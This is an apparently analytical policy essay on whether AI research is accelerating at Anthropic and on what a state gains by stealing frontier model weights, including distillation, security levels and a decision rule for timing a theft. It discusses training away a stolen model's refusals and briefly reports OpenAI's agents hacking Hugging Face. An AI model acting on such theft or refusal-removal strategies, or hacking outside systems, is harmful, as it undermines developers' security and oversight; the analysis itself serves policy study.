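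Software must have improved 2.8 times as fast as before to speed up overall AI progress 1.9 times, assuming that computing power kept to its old pace and that each normally provides half of AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume. That is far short of the eightfold speed-up in their median case, but their case begins only when AI can replace every human researcher. METR's finding still exceeded the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, as the blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

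The result depends a lot on the method. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Epoch's public index has risen steadily since 2024, with no comparable break. Earlier in the year, Todd had noticed a difference between the two indices in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Claude Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's. His best guess at the reason was that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks. He would rather watch that index because those skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. But success is also easiest to check on those tasks, and METR acknowledged that its figure might therefore exaggerate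 the real improvement.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

It is also unclear whether the pace is still rising. In September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the company's speed-up at 1.5 times or more, without claiming a doubling. The figure for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR got 1.9 after adding newer, unreleased models. These estimates increase, but they cover many of the same months, and all three fall within METR's confidence interval. A year of data may be enough to show that the pace has risen, but it takes longer to show that it is still rising.

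Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, those with access to Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its wording. In a 2025 trial by METR researchers, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers slower.

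### How much the loop gives back

AI improvements that speed up research can double the pace of progress even if the loop can't run by itself. Suppose that people and chips would have produced one year of progress, and the resulting AI improvements speed up research enough to add another half-year. That half-year adds a quarter, the quarter adds an eighth, and so on, for a total of two years. If people stopped contributing, however, each round would be half the size of the one before, and progress would soon die away.

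A return of two-thirds would triple progress, a return of nine-tenths would multiply it by ten, and at a return of one the sum has no limit. So a loop can strengthen a little with each generation and have modest effects for years, until the return nears one and the same small improvement makes an enormous difference.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how close AI is to that point. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency (how little computation it takes to train a model to a given standard) both roughly triple each year, so 1% more effort gives about 1% more efficiency. By their estimate, 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. To keep the loop going, that gain has to raise research effort by another 1%, so a full point has to raise it by about 15%.

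The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or three-fifths of what the loop needs. The true value is probably even lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very likely too high, and because human labour is only one input to research.

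This calculation is sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, but they cite another estimate of tenfold. At the tenfold rate, the required gain drops to about 7% per point, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. The threefold rate is more plausible, however. Combined with training computation growing four to five times a year, it implies a rise of about 17 index points a year, while the tenfold rate implies about 25. Epoch measured about 15.

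An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the staff's newer answers were accurate and the best internal model were less than about five points better than Mythos 5, the gain per point would be above 15%. A Slack poll is weak evidence, but Cunningham and colleagues also think the return has been rising. Two of them wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

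The loop might also strengthen for a while and then stall. Suppose half the computation in training goes into a process that AI is good at improving and half into one that it can't improve. Even if AI reduces the first half to nothing, training will still need half as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt", and on a graph it might look exactly like the start of an intelligence explosion.

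In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects more generally that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow part of a process can hold back the rest, and that huge increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in tasks such as chess. Eth and Davidson's r suggests an answer to the point about ideas, because it already allows for each improvement being harder to find than the last. As Thorstad would expect, economists have found that research in older industries, from farming to semiconductors, needs ever more effort to sustain the same rate of progress. But those industries had no comparable loop, since better seeds, for example, don't do agricultural research. Thorstad's point about slow parts is harder to answer.

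### When experiments need chips

Experiments are the most obvious slow part of AI research, and the bottleneck that worried Aschenbrenner most. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't feed directly into a released model.

How much this holds research back depends on the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. At zero, researchers and chips are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. At high values, clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The table shows how the speed of research changes when the number of chips stays the same. It assumes that, at the start, a small percentage increase in researchers helps as much as the same percentage increase in chips.

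| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 10 times as many researchers | With 100 times as many | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is 0.5, automating every researcher would at most double the pace of research with compute held fixed. If it is 2, a hundredfold increase in researchers would make research 30 times as fast, and a software intelligence explosion would be much more plausible.

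In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from leading AI companies to try to measure how well researchers can substitute for chips. In one version of their model, the two are good substitutes. The other version accounts for the possibility that experiments have to grow along with the largest models. In that version, researchers and chips are complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a large model, and the data can't settle that.

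Estimates of r have a similar problem. Davidson and Houlden's median is 1.2, and Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply about 1. But research staff and experimental computing power have both roughly tripled each year, so these estimates measure the effect of increasing both together. An explosion on a fixed stock of chips would multiply only the researchers. Suppose doubling both makes software twice as good. If the elasticity is 1, doubling the researchers alone makes it only about 41% better, so r for researchers alone is 0.5 and the loop fades.

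Eth and Davidson's higher estimate also counts gains in the quality of AI researchers, and a much better researcher might need fewer experiments. Someone who thinks large experiments are unavoidable will draw a lower estimate from the same history. Neither view has been tested directly, because no leading company has yet multiplied its researchers many times over while keeping its chips constant.

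Chips may also limit how much a company gains from good ideas it already has. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that new training methods help large models more than small ones. If so, a burst of better methods might bring only limited progress until the company had enough chips to train larger models. Another possible explanation, they note, is that researchers expected models to grow and looked for methods that would suit large ones. With a fixed number of chips, those researchers might have looked for and found different methods.

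METR saw no sign that algorithms, chips or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Even if METR is right, Anthropic expects to keep adding chips, so rapid progress that year would not show that AI research done by AI can compound without more chips.

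### What to watch over the next year

The clearest sign in favour of the threshold view would be one company's pace rising further, from about twice the old rate to three or four times, while its chip supply grew no faster than before. A rise with each new internal model would be stronger evidence than a single jump, which a growth spurt could also produce. It would also help if companies measured productivity better, for example by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams and comparing their progress with that of teams still using the old one. If each index point added well over 15% to research output, the loop could probably sustain itself.

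On the lead view, it matters more whether rivals speed up at the same time. If OpenAI and Google also double their pace within a few months of Anthropic, research may be compounding at all three companies without any of them pulling ahead. METR's figure is lower, at 1.4, when other companies' models are included, which might mean that those companies have accelerated less. But METR had inside access only to Anthropic, so the comparison presumably leaves out the other companies' best unreleased models.

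Fast progress confined to programming, mathematics and other easily checked work would favour the adoption view. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If executives answered a similar survey the same way in late 2027, after another year of doubled progress, a large lead on Anthropic's index would look much less useful to a state.

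Anthropic's automation index will soon provide another test. Extrapolating from only a few months of its data, Todd estimated that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The forecast is specific enough to check. If AI came to lead most of the research and the pace stayed near twice the old rate, the case for an explosion would be much weaker. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace.

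## What a stolen copy gives a state that has less computing power

The owner still has its model after a theft, so a thief can get ahead only with more chips, better ways of using the model, or fewer restraints. A government might, for instance, skip months of safety testing or use the model for work the company forbids. More chips are the least likely advantage, because American companies have far more than their foreign rivals.

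A state that stole a frontier model could be level with the United States and several months ahead of neighbours that had to rely on free models.

### Whether theft cancels a lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that theft makes huge leads unlikely, which implies that a model may not be decisive for its owner if a rival can steal it in time. The thief needs the skill to use its copy, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that AI systems might supply some of that skill.

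In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, the leader wins if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to build a defence. Theft cuts the lag to the time the thief needs to copy the model and get it running. If that is two months, having the model first is worth very little for an attack that takes three years to prepare, but a six-week hacking campaign could be over before the thief has the model running. Theft doesn't supply more chips, so a state that can run only a few copies will also be slower to build its defence.

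A thief therefore has only modest prospects of beating the owner. If a model is decisive only for a sole holder, a stolen copy can't make the thief dominant. But it might stop the owner from becoming dominant, and a government that feared domination could value that more than any gain of its own. So W, the value of the later model, can be very high even for a state that doesn't expect to gain an advantage over the owner.

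### Two sides with the same model

The number of chips a state has limits how many copies of a model can work at once and how many experiments they can run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that if a new method helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold. Likewise, a stolen model doesn't narrow the gap if it helps both sides equally.

Suppose the owner has a million chips and the state has 100,000. Both start with the same model and use it for AI research, each using half its chips to run AI researchers and half to run experiments. If each researcher takes ten chips, the owner has 50,000 researchers and the state has 5,000. Many of the owner's researchers will try similar ideas, so suppose it progresses only five times as fast as the state, rather than ten. After a year, the state will have got as far as the owner did in 2.4 months, which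 puts it 9.6 months behind.

| How much faster the owner's research goes | State's lag after six months | State's lag after a year | Time until the state is half a year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 4.8 months | 9.6 months | 7.5 months |
| 10 times | 5.4 months | 10.8 months | 6.7 months |

These lags are the same whether or not research compounds, as long as the owner stays faster by the same factor at every level of software. Both sides follow the same curve, but the state follows it more slowly. Compounding does make a given lag more serious. If the owner's software doubles in efficiency every two months and the state's every ten, then after ten months the owner's software is 32 times as efficient as it was at the start, while the state's is twice as efficient.

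The example assumes the state learns nothing from anyone else. In practice it would keep reading published research and copying American products, which is how followers have kept their lag to around half a year so far. So the theft would give the state some months of near-equality, after which it would probably return gradually to its usual lag and stay there.

The owner also uses some of its computing power to serve customers, which a secret state project would not have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that it used about half its computing power that year to serve around a billion users. If the state put all its chips into research while the owner put in half, a tenfold disadvantage in total computing power would become a fivefold disadvantage in research.

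### How large the gap is

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The gap would widen if China had to rely on its own factories, because the United States makes about 50 times as much new computing power. But by the end of 2027, about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power is expected to come from American chips, which Chinese companies buy, smuggle or, most often, rent abroad.

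Comparisons between individual companies and data centres give similar ratios. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

A determined government could do better than these ratios suggest by pooling its country's chips. If four American companies shared America's computing power equally, each would have only four times as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's. But the project would have to take chips away from Alibaba, ByteDance and all their customers. It might also be unable to use the chips rented abroad. Running a stolen American model in a data centre in Malaysia or Norway would be risky, since the owner of the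 chips might discover it and the US government could press for the contract to end.

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, RAND researcher Lennart Heim expected Chinese models to equal American ones on benchmarks, but thought America's larger stock of chips would still give it a great advantage in transforming its economy. Heim was writing about competition without theft, but a state that stole an American model would be in the same position, with a model as good as America's and far fewer chips to run it on.

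### When the ability comes from computation at use

Reasoning models do better when they are allowed to work on a problem for longer. According to studies cited in the philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), using ten times as much computation on a task often improves the result about as much as using three to ten times as much to train the model. Ord argued that if companies improved their models mainly by using more computation on each task, stolen weights would be worth less, because the thief would still have to pay for that computation whenever it used the model.

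Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and the work a state wants to do with it costs $100 million in computing. Stealing the weights saves the state 91% of the combined cost. Suppose another model reaches the same ability by reasoning at great length, so that training costs $100 million and the same work costs $1 billion. Stealing that model saves only 9%.

Fewer copies could also run at once. Ord cites an estimate by Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computation, the number would fall to tens of thousands, and a state with a tenth of the chips could run thousands. The owner would still have ten times as many copies as the thief, but the thief might no longer have enough to run a large research programme or help a whole civil service.

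Ord also described the opposite case, in which companies spend the extra computation during training. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind. It played 25,000 games against itself, searching through many possible continuations before each move, and then trained its network to predict the moves this search had chosen. The improved network could pick good moves with much less searching, and the cycle began again. Someone who stole the final network would benefit from that searching without having to do the computation themselves.

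So the value of the weights depends on whether computation goes into training a model or running it, and companies have been putting more into both. Ord's first case assumed that training would stay at roughly the scale of GPT-4, but the computation used for training has kept growing several-fold a year. His argument still holds for the hardest problems, on which the best models reason longest. Even there, having less computing power limits a state less than it seems to, because the state can choose which problems to use it on. It could give a thousand times the normal amount of computation to one important problem and use an open model that needs little computation for everything else.

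### Weights and methods

A stolen model loses value quickly. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about fourfold each year, as methods and chips improve. If reproducing a model would cost a state $400 million today, a stolen copy saves it that much now, but the state could train an equally good model for $100 million in a year and $25 million in two.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training and running models, help with the next model as well. Helen Toner, who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that they include model designs, training recipes, practical know-how and new research ideas. She added that such a secret often fits into a few sentences, and that researchers carry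 many of them in their heads from one employer to the next.

OpenAI's spending gives some idea of what the secrets are worth. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent about $4.5 billion, nine-tenths of its research computing costs, on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Most of that money went toward finding out what works. A rival that had the secrets could avoid much of that expense, though it would still have to pay for its own training runs. With only the weights, it would avoid the whole cost of developing one model but would then have to pay the full cost of developing a better one.

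But rivals often work out such secrets independently. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies had their own within months. Releasing a product reveals that something can be done, which is a large part of the secret. Stealing a method that others will find in six months saves a thief about six months, or less if the method only works well in models too large for the thief to train.

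Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he says he wrote hastily, argues that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the company made it, unless the company trained it on internal documents. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the company's secrets too. If so, a state may not have to choose between weights and secrets. Toner's examples suggest that secrets are easier to steal. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of its technology, and in January 2026 a court convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of stealing confidential material that was largely about AI chips.

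Secrets have another advantage for a state that plans to wait for a better model, because it can steal them a few at a time from several companies and use each one immediately. If one leak is discovered, the others may continue.

### What distillation already provides

A state can also get much of what it wants through distillation, which requires an account, or thousands of them, but no access to the weights.

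CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from an American security think tank, describes the main ways to distil a stronger model without its owner's permission. A developer can extract the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, or use it to write training examples, clean up existing data or grade the answers of the model being trained. This work runs on American chips, which leaves the Chinese developer's own chips free for other work. Once one Chinese company has absorbed an ability, others can distil it from that company's model.

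In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly Chinese actors of running "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and America's cybersecurity agency published a joint advisory that named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax. It also listed the American models each had targeted since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies regard distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

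Toner is more cautious. She told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but that nobody can use it to steal a whole model and it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Chan said much the same when he testified in the House of Representatives that month, and pointed to the companies' original research. Beren (2026) grants in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that answers from frontier models are a very good way to start teaching a model to reason, but thinks people have oversold their effect. Even Kratsios wrote in his memo, as quoted by Asia Times, that models made by distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

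The volume of copied material doesn't settle how much the copying helped. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with three Chinese companies, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert put at 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples thought to have gone into DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model from January 2025. But in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert says that most distillation uses many tokens to process existing data and produce a few good training examples. He called the probable impact of the three campaigns very mixed. In *How distillation is used today*, he also disputes the idea that Chinese companies use the strongest American models as teachers while their own models learn by trial and error. He argues that this would cost too much and help too little.

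CNAS replies to such doubts that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't go to so much trouble if distillation didn't help. Their effort is good evidence that it helps, but weak evidence of how much. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the Chinese companies have.

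The available estimates are rough but similar. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach nearly the same broad ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. These last two figures are consistent, because a fourfold gain would reduce a sixteenfold disadvantage to a fourfold one, which is half the gap if each doubling counts equally.

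80,000 Hours reports that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, but its actual lag is about half that. Distillation probably cuts the lag by less than half, since the talent and original research that Toner and Chan describe should also explain some of the difference.

### What theft would still add

If distillation has already closed up to half the gap, stealing a model would close the rest, at least briefly and only in the model itself. Distillation can't close the whole gap, but it can be repeated with every new model. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A state with a single chance at theft gets one model and then has to go back to distillation.

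The better distillation works, the less a state gains by stealing a model. If American companies managed to stop distillation, they would therefore increase the reward for theft.

Theft adds most when a company restricts access to its best model. Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos Preview with only about 40 organisations in the United States and Britain, Security Management reported in April 2026. A Chinese developer couldn't open thousands of accounts and query it, although Anthropic was already investigating claims that unauthorised users had got in. A model that a company uses only internally is even harder to reach. If the leading companies keep their strongest models to themselves, as Epoch AI thinks they might, the lag measured on public models will understate what a thief could gain.

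A thief short of chips could also distil the stolen model into a smaller one. Unlike someone distilling a model through the developer's service, it would see all of the model's reasoning and couldn't have its accounts closed. DeepSeek distilled its own model R1, which uses 37 billion of its weights at a time, by training a series of smaller models on its answers. According to Epoch AI, one with 7 billion weights scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems where R1 scored 97%, but only 49% on hard science questions where R1 scored 72%. A state that wanted a few particular skills could get them with less computing power, but it would lose more of the broad ability that makes a frontier model worth stealing.

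### Uses that need few chips

Searching for software flaws is perhaps the best use of a stolen model for a state with little computing power. A spy agency can concentrate on a few targets and needs only one flaw that works, while defenders have to search everything they run. This use depends heavily on having the newest generation, because defenders who have had the same model for months will have repaired many of the flaws it can find, as Firefox's developers did with Mythos Preview. An older model would still be useful against hospitals, factories and ministries that are slow to update their software.

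A state might also study the model to learn where it fails. If an American agency relies on a model to sort intelligence reports, a rival with its own copy can test what the model overlooks without the company noticing. The rival only needs to run a few copies at once, but they must be the version the agency uses, which in a large bureaucracy may be a generation or two old. The findings lose their value when the agency changes models, unless the new one has the same faults.

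A state that has the weights can train away the model's refusals and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development, for example. This takes far less computing power than training the model. But a state can do the same to any open-weight model it downloads, and much of the work it would use the model for doesn't need the newest generation. CNAS reports that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek.

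A stolen model would earn a state less money than one might expect. Banerjee thinks a state such as Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI's prices if it offered the model to the public, because it lacks the chips and the scale. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but he doubts even that, because the free models are so close in capability.

Building a successor takes more chips. Toner told the senators that a thief can modify a stolen model or build on it. A state could therefore continue training from the stolen weights and skip the long, expensive first stage. Any model better than the state's own would help, and a newer one would help more. The state's progress from there would depend on its own researchers and any methods it had stolen along with the weights.

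Banerjee sees the most value in stealing an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. He imagines one that makes research five times as fast and lets a lagging country leap ahead. Speeding up research is the use that depends most on having the newest generation, and it also needs the most chips. If the stolen model makes both sides five times as fast, the side that was slower before the theft is still slower after it.

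## Whether a patient thief gains by waiting

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) imagine a state that faces this choice. Their scenario describes, month by month, how an American company might automate AI research. They based it on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they present it as one of many possible futures. Its dates may be too early. In July 2025 they moved their median forecast for an AI that outperforms the best programmers back by a year and a half. Later dates would not change the reasoning about theft much.

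### A theft in fiction

By early 2026 the fictional company, OpenBrain, is using a model called Agent-1 for its own research, which makes its progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. In mid-2026, China's hackers think they can steal OpenBrain's weights with help from spies, "but perhaps only once", since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders can steal Agent-1 now, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, or wait for a better model and risk losing their access.

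China waits until January 2027, when OpenBrain has Agent-2. The model triples the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms, and the company keeps it for internal use. In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the American government, and the President adds security requirements to the company's defence contract, but they come too late. The Chinese leadership has understood how important Agent-2 is and orders the theft, which succeeds. A monitoring system detects an unusual transfer, so the American government soon learns of the theft. Russia tries to steal the same model and fails, because it has waited too long and put too little effort into infiltrating the right places.

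The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage. OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so a similar theft would take more than three months. Meanwhile, Agent-3 raises OpenBrain's research speed-up to 4 times in March and 10 times in June, and the speed-up reaches 25 times by August. By then China has Agent-2 working and has trained it further, but China is progressing only about half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it lacks chips. Some Chinese officials want to try to steal the weights again, perhaps by getting into a data centre, and others urge action against Taiwan.

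The theft helps cut China's lag from six months to two, but the lag grows when measured in algorithmic progress. Six months at 1.5 times the ordinary pace equals nine months of ordinary progress, while two months at 10 to 25 times the ordinary pace equals 20 to 50 months.

Even so, China was right to wait for Agent-2 if a model's value is proportional to how much research it adds. Agent-1 adds 50% to the ordinary pace of research and Agent-2 adds 200%, so Agent-2 is worth four times as much. Waiting was a good bet unless China had at least a 75% chance of losing its access in between. But by the same reasoning, China should then have waited again, because by June Agent-3 adds 900%, 4.5 times as much as Agent-2. A thief that considers only how good the next model will be can keep waiting until it loses access.

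A reader who commented on the scenario before its release later doubted that China would commit only one theft, and expected it to steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, or at least what the model had learned from reinforcement learning, a late stage of training by trial and error. Limits on outgoing data protect a model well only if its file is huge. If future models are smaller, or a thief can compress them, the limits will delay the thief less. The reader still thought a single theft was plausible, though less likely. OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes very good, and an operation that takes months can't happen many times during a fast intelligence explosion.

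### How soon the way in might close

Romeo Dean, who helped to write the scenario, sets out its security assumptions in *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement that adapts RAND's five security levels. A company reaches a level when it has a 95% chance of stopping that level's kind of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. At level 3, the attacker is a criminal syndicate or an insider with up to $1 million to spend. At level 4, it is a leading intelligence agency running an ordinary operation with a budget of up to $10 million. At level 5, it is one of the most capable states running a top-priority operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

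The table gives Dean's forecasts from April 2025. The speed-ups apply only to algorithmic progress, which accounts for about half of overall AI progress by the scenario's estimate.

| Date | Security level of OpenBrain's weights | OpenBrain's research speed-up | DeepCent's research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2 | 1.3 times | 1.15 times |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
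| April 2027 | 3 | 5 times | 4 times |
| August 2027 | 4 | 25 times | 10 times |
| December 2027 | 5 | 1,000 times | 200 times |

In these forecasts, the theft helps DeepCent only briefly. Its research speed rises from three-quarters of OpenBrain's in December 2026 to four-fifths in April 2027, two months after the theft, then falls to a fifth by December 2027.

Dean expects OpenBrain to need about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5, even with a top-priority government effort. The government steps in partly because of the theft and partly because the models have become so capable, so a thief that held back could lose its access anyway.

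Parts of the forecast rest on small polls of people at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. In January 2025, ten participants put the chance that a cluster the size of OpenAI's Stargate would reach level 5 before 2028 at 41.5%. Dean raised that estimate because AI advances so quickly in the scenario. Anyone who expects slower progress should also expect theft to remain feasible for longer.

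### A rule for a single theft

The following rule is only an illustration, and its inputs are not measurements. Suppose a thief's access has the same chance, s, of surviving from each model generation to the next, so its chance of surviving k generations is s^k. A thief that can steal only once then gains by waiting k generations if the later model is worth more than 1/s^k times as much as today's.

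| Chance that access survives one generation | Value needed to wait one generation | Two generations | Three generations | Five generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 times today's | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.7 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 2.9 times | 5.9 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 32 times |

If a generation lasts six months, an s of 0.7 gives the thief about an even chance of keeping its access for a year. The participants in Dean's second poll were less hopeful about defences. Their 41.5% chance of level 5 implies an s of about 0.91, assuming that the chance is spread evenly over three years and that nothing below level 5 would keep the thief out.

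However, that is roughly the chance that some way in still exists. A spy may change jobs, or the company may replace the system the thief relies on, long before the company is safe from every state. A thief that has spent years preparing one way in can't quickly replace it, so its own s is probably lower.

A company may also tighten its security after an incident the thief had no part in. In August 2026, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. A month earlier, OpenAI's own agents had hacked Hugging Face, and outside security researchers had got into employees' ChatGPT accounts and some internal systems. If a thief has a 90% chance of keeping its access through a company's routine improvements, and there is an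 80% chance that no other intruder or accident causes a clampdown, then s is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

### What each view implies for the thief

If every generation is worth the same to the thief, the thief should steal now, however safe its access seems. On the lead view, every generation is worth the same as long as the thief's lag stays constant. A growing lag can justify waiting, but only if it grows quickly. Suppose the lag will grow from six months to nine over the next two generations. The later model would be worth about 1.5 times as much as today's, but at an s of 0.7 it would have to be worth twice as much to justify the wait.

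If the adoption view is right, the thief has even less reason to wait, because its firms and ministries could spend that time learning to use today's model.

Only the threshold view gives the thief a strong reason to hold back. Suppose a decisive model would be worth 20 times as much as today's and would arrive in three generations, if it is possible at all. If it turns out not to be possible, the third model is worth the same as today's. With an s of 0.7, waiting pays if the thief thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that the decisive model will exist:

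0.7³ × (20q + 1 − q) > 1, so q > 0.10.

Here q is the chance that the decisive model will exist. Ten per cent is low enough that a state could reach it without being convinced of the threshold view. But that figure depends heavily on the assumption that the decisive model would be worth 20 times as much as today's. If it were worth only five times as much, the thief would need to be about 48% sure that it will exist.

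Knowing when the decisive model will come matters almost as much. Suppose it is equally likely to be any of the next five generations, and the thief gets the extra value only by stealing that one. A thief that plans to steal the third generation then has only a fifth of its earlier chance of being right, so it needs q to be above about 50%. It would do better to steal the next model, which is just as likely to be decisive and easier to reach. The table shows the average value of four plans, with today's model valued at 1.

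| Plan | If q is 10% | If q is 25% | If q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal today's model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Steal the next model, whatever it is | 0.97 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Steal the third model, whatever it is | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Wait until the decisive model appears, or take the fifth if it hasn't | 0.93 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

The last plan requires someone who can recognise the decisive model when it appears. When q is 50%, recognising it doubles the value of the theft compared with the best blind plan. A spy who reads internal research results might be able to do this, but someone who follows public benchmarks probably couldn't. The spy would also have to judge correctly a kind of model that nobody has seen before, and acting on a false alarm would use up the only theft.

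The assumption that a later model is worthless for this purpose is a strong one. If a decisive model comes in the second generation, the third is presumably at least as good. A thief that steals the third would then have a three-in-five chance of getting the necessary ability, and q would have to be only about 17%. This helps a patient thief only if the owner hasn't already used its advantage by the time the third model arrives.

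### If one theft does not rule out another

A thief that can steal twice might take today's model and still come back for the decisive one. Suppose the decisive model is certain to arrive in three generations. Waiting for it is worth 0.343 × 20, or about 6.9 times the value of today's model. Stealing today's model first adds the value of that model, or 1, but risks losing the 6.9, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that it ends the thief's access is below about 15%.

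A thief that is less sure a decisive model will exist can accept a larger risk of losing its access by stealing early. If the chance that the model will exist is 50%, stealing now is better than waiting as long as the chance of losing access is below about 28%. If it is 25%, that limit rises to 51%. If it is 10%, stealing now is better even if the thief is certain to lose its access.

The chance that an early theft ends access depends on whether anyone notices and how well they respond. The ten people in Dean's second poll gave a 46.9% chance that the American government would learn of a 2027 theft of weights within a month. If it learned that China had stolen a model able to solve every task in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they gave a 32.8% chance that it would urgently raise security to level 5 within six months. Multiplying the two gives about 15%, almost exactly the limit for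 a thief that is certain of the decisive model.

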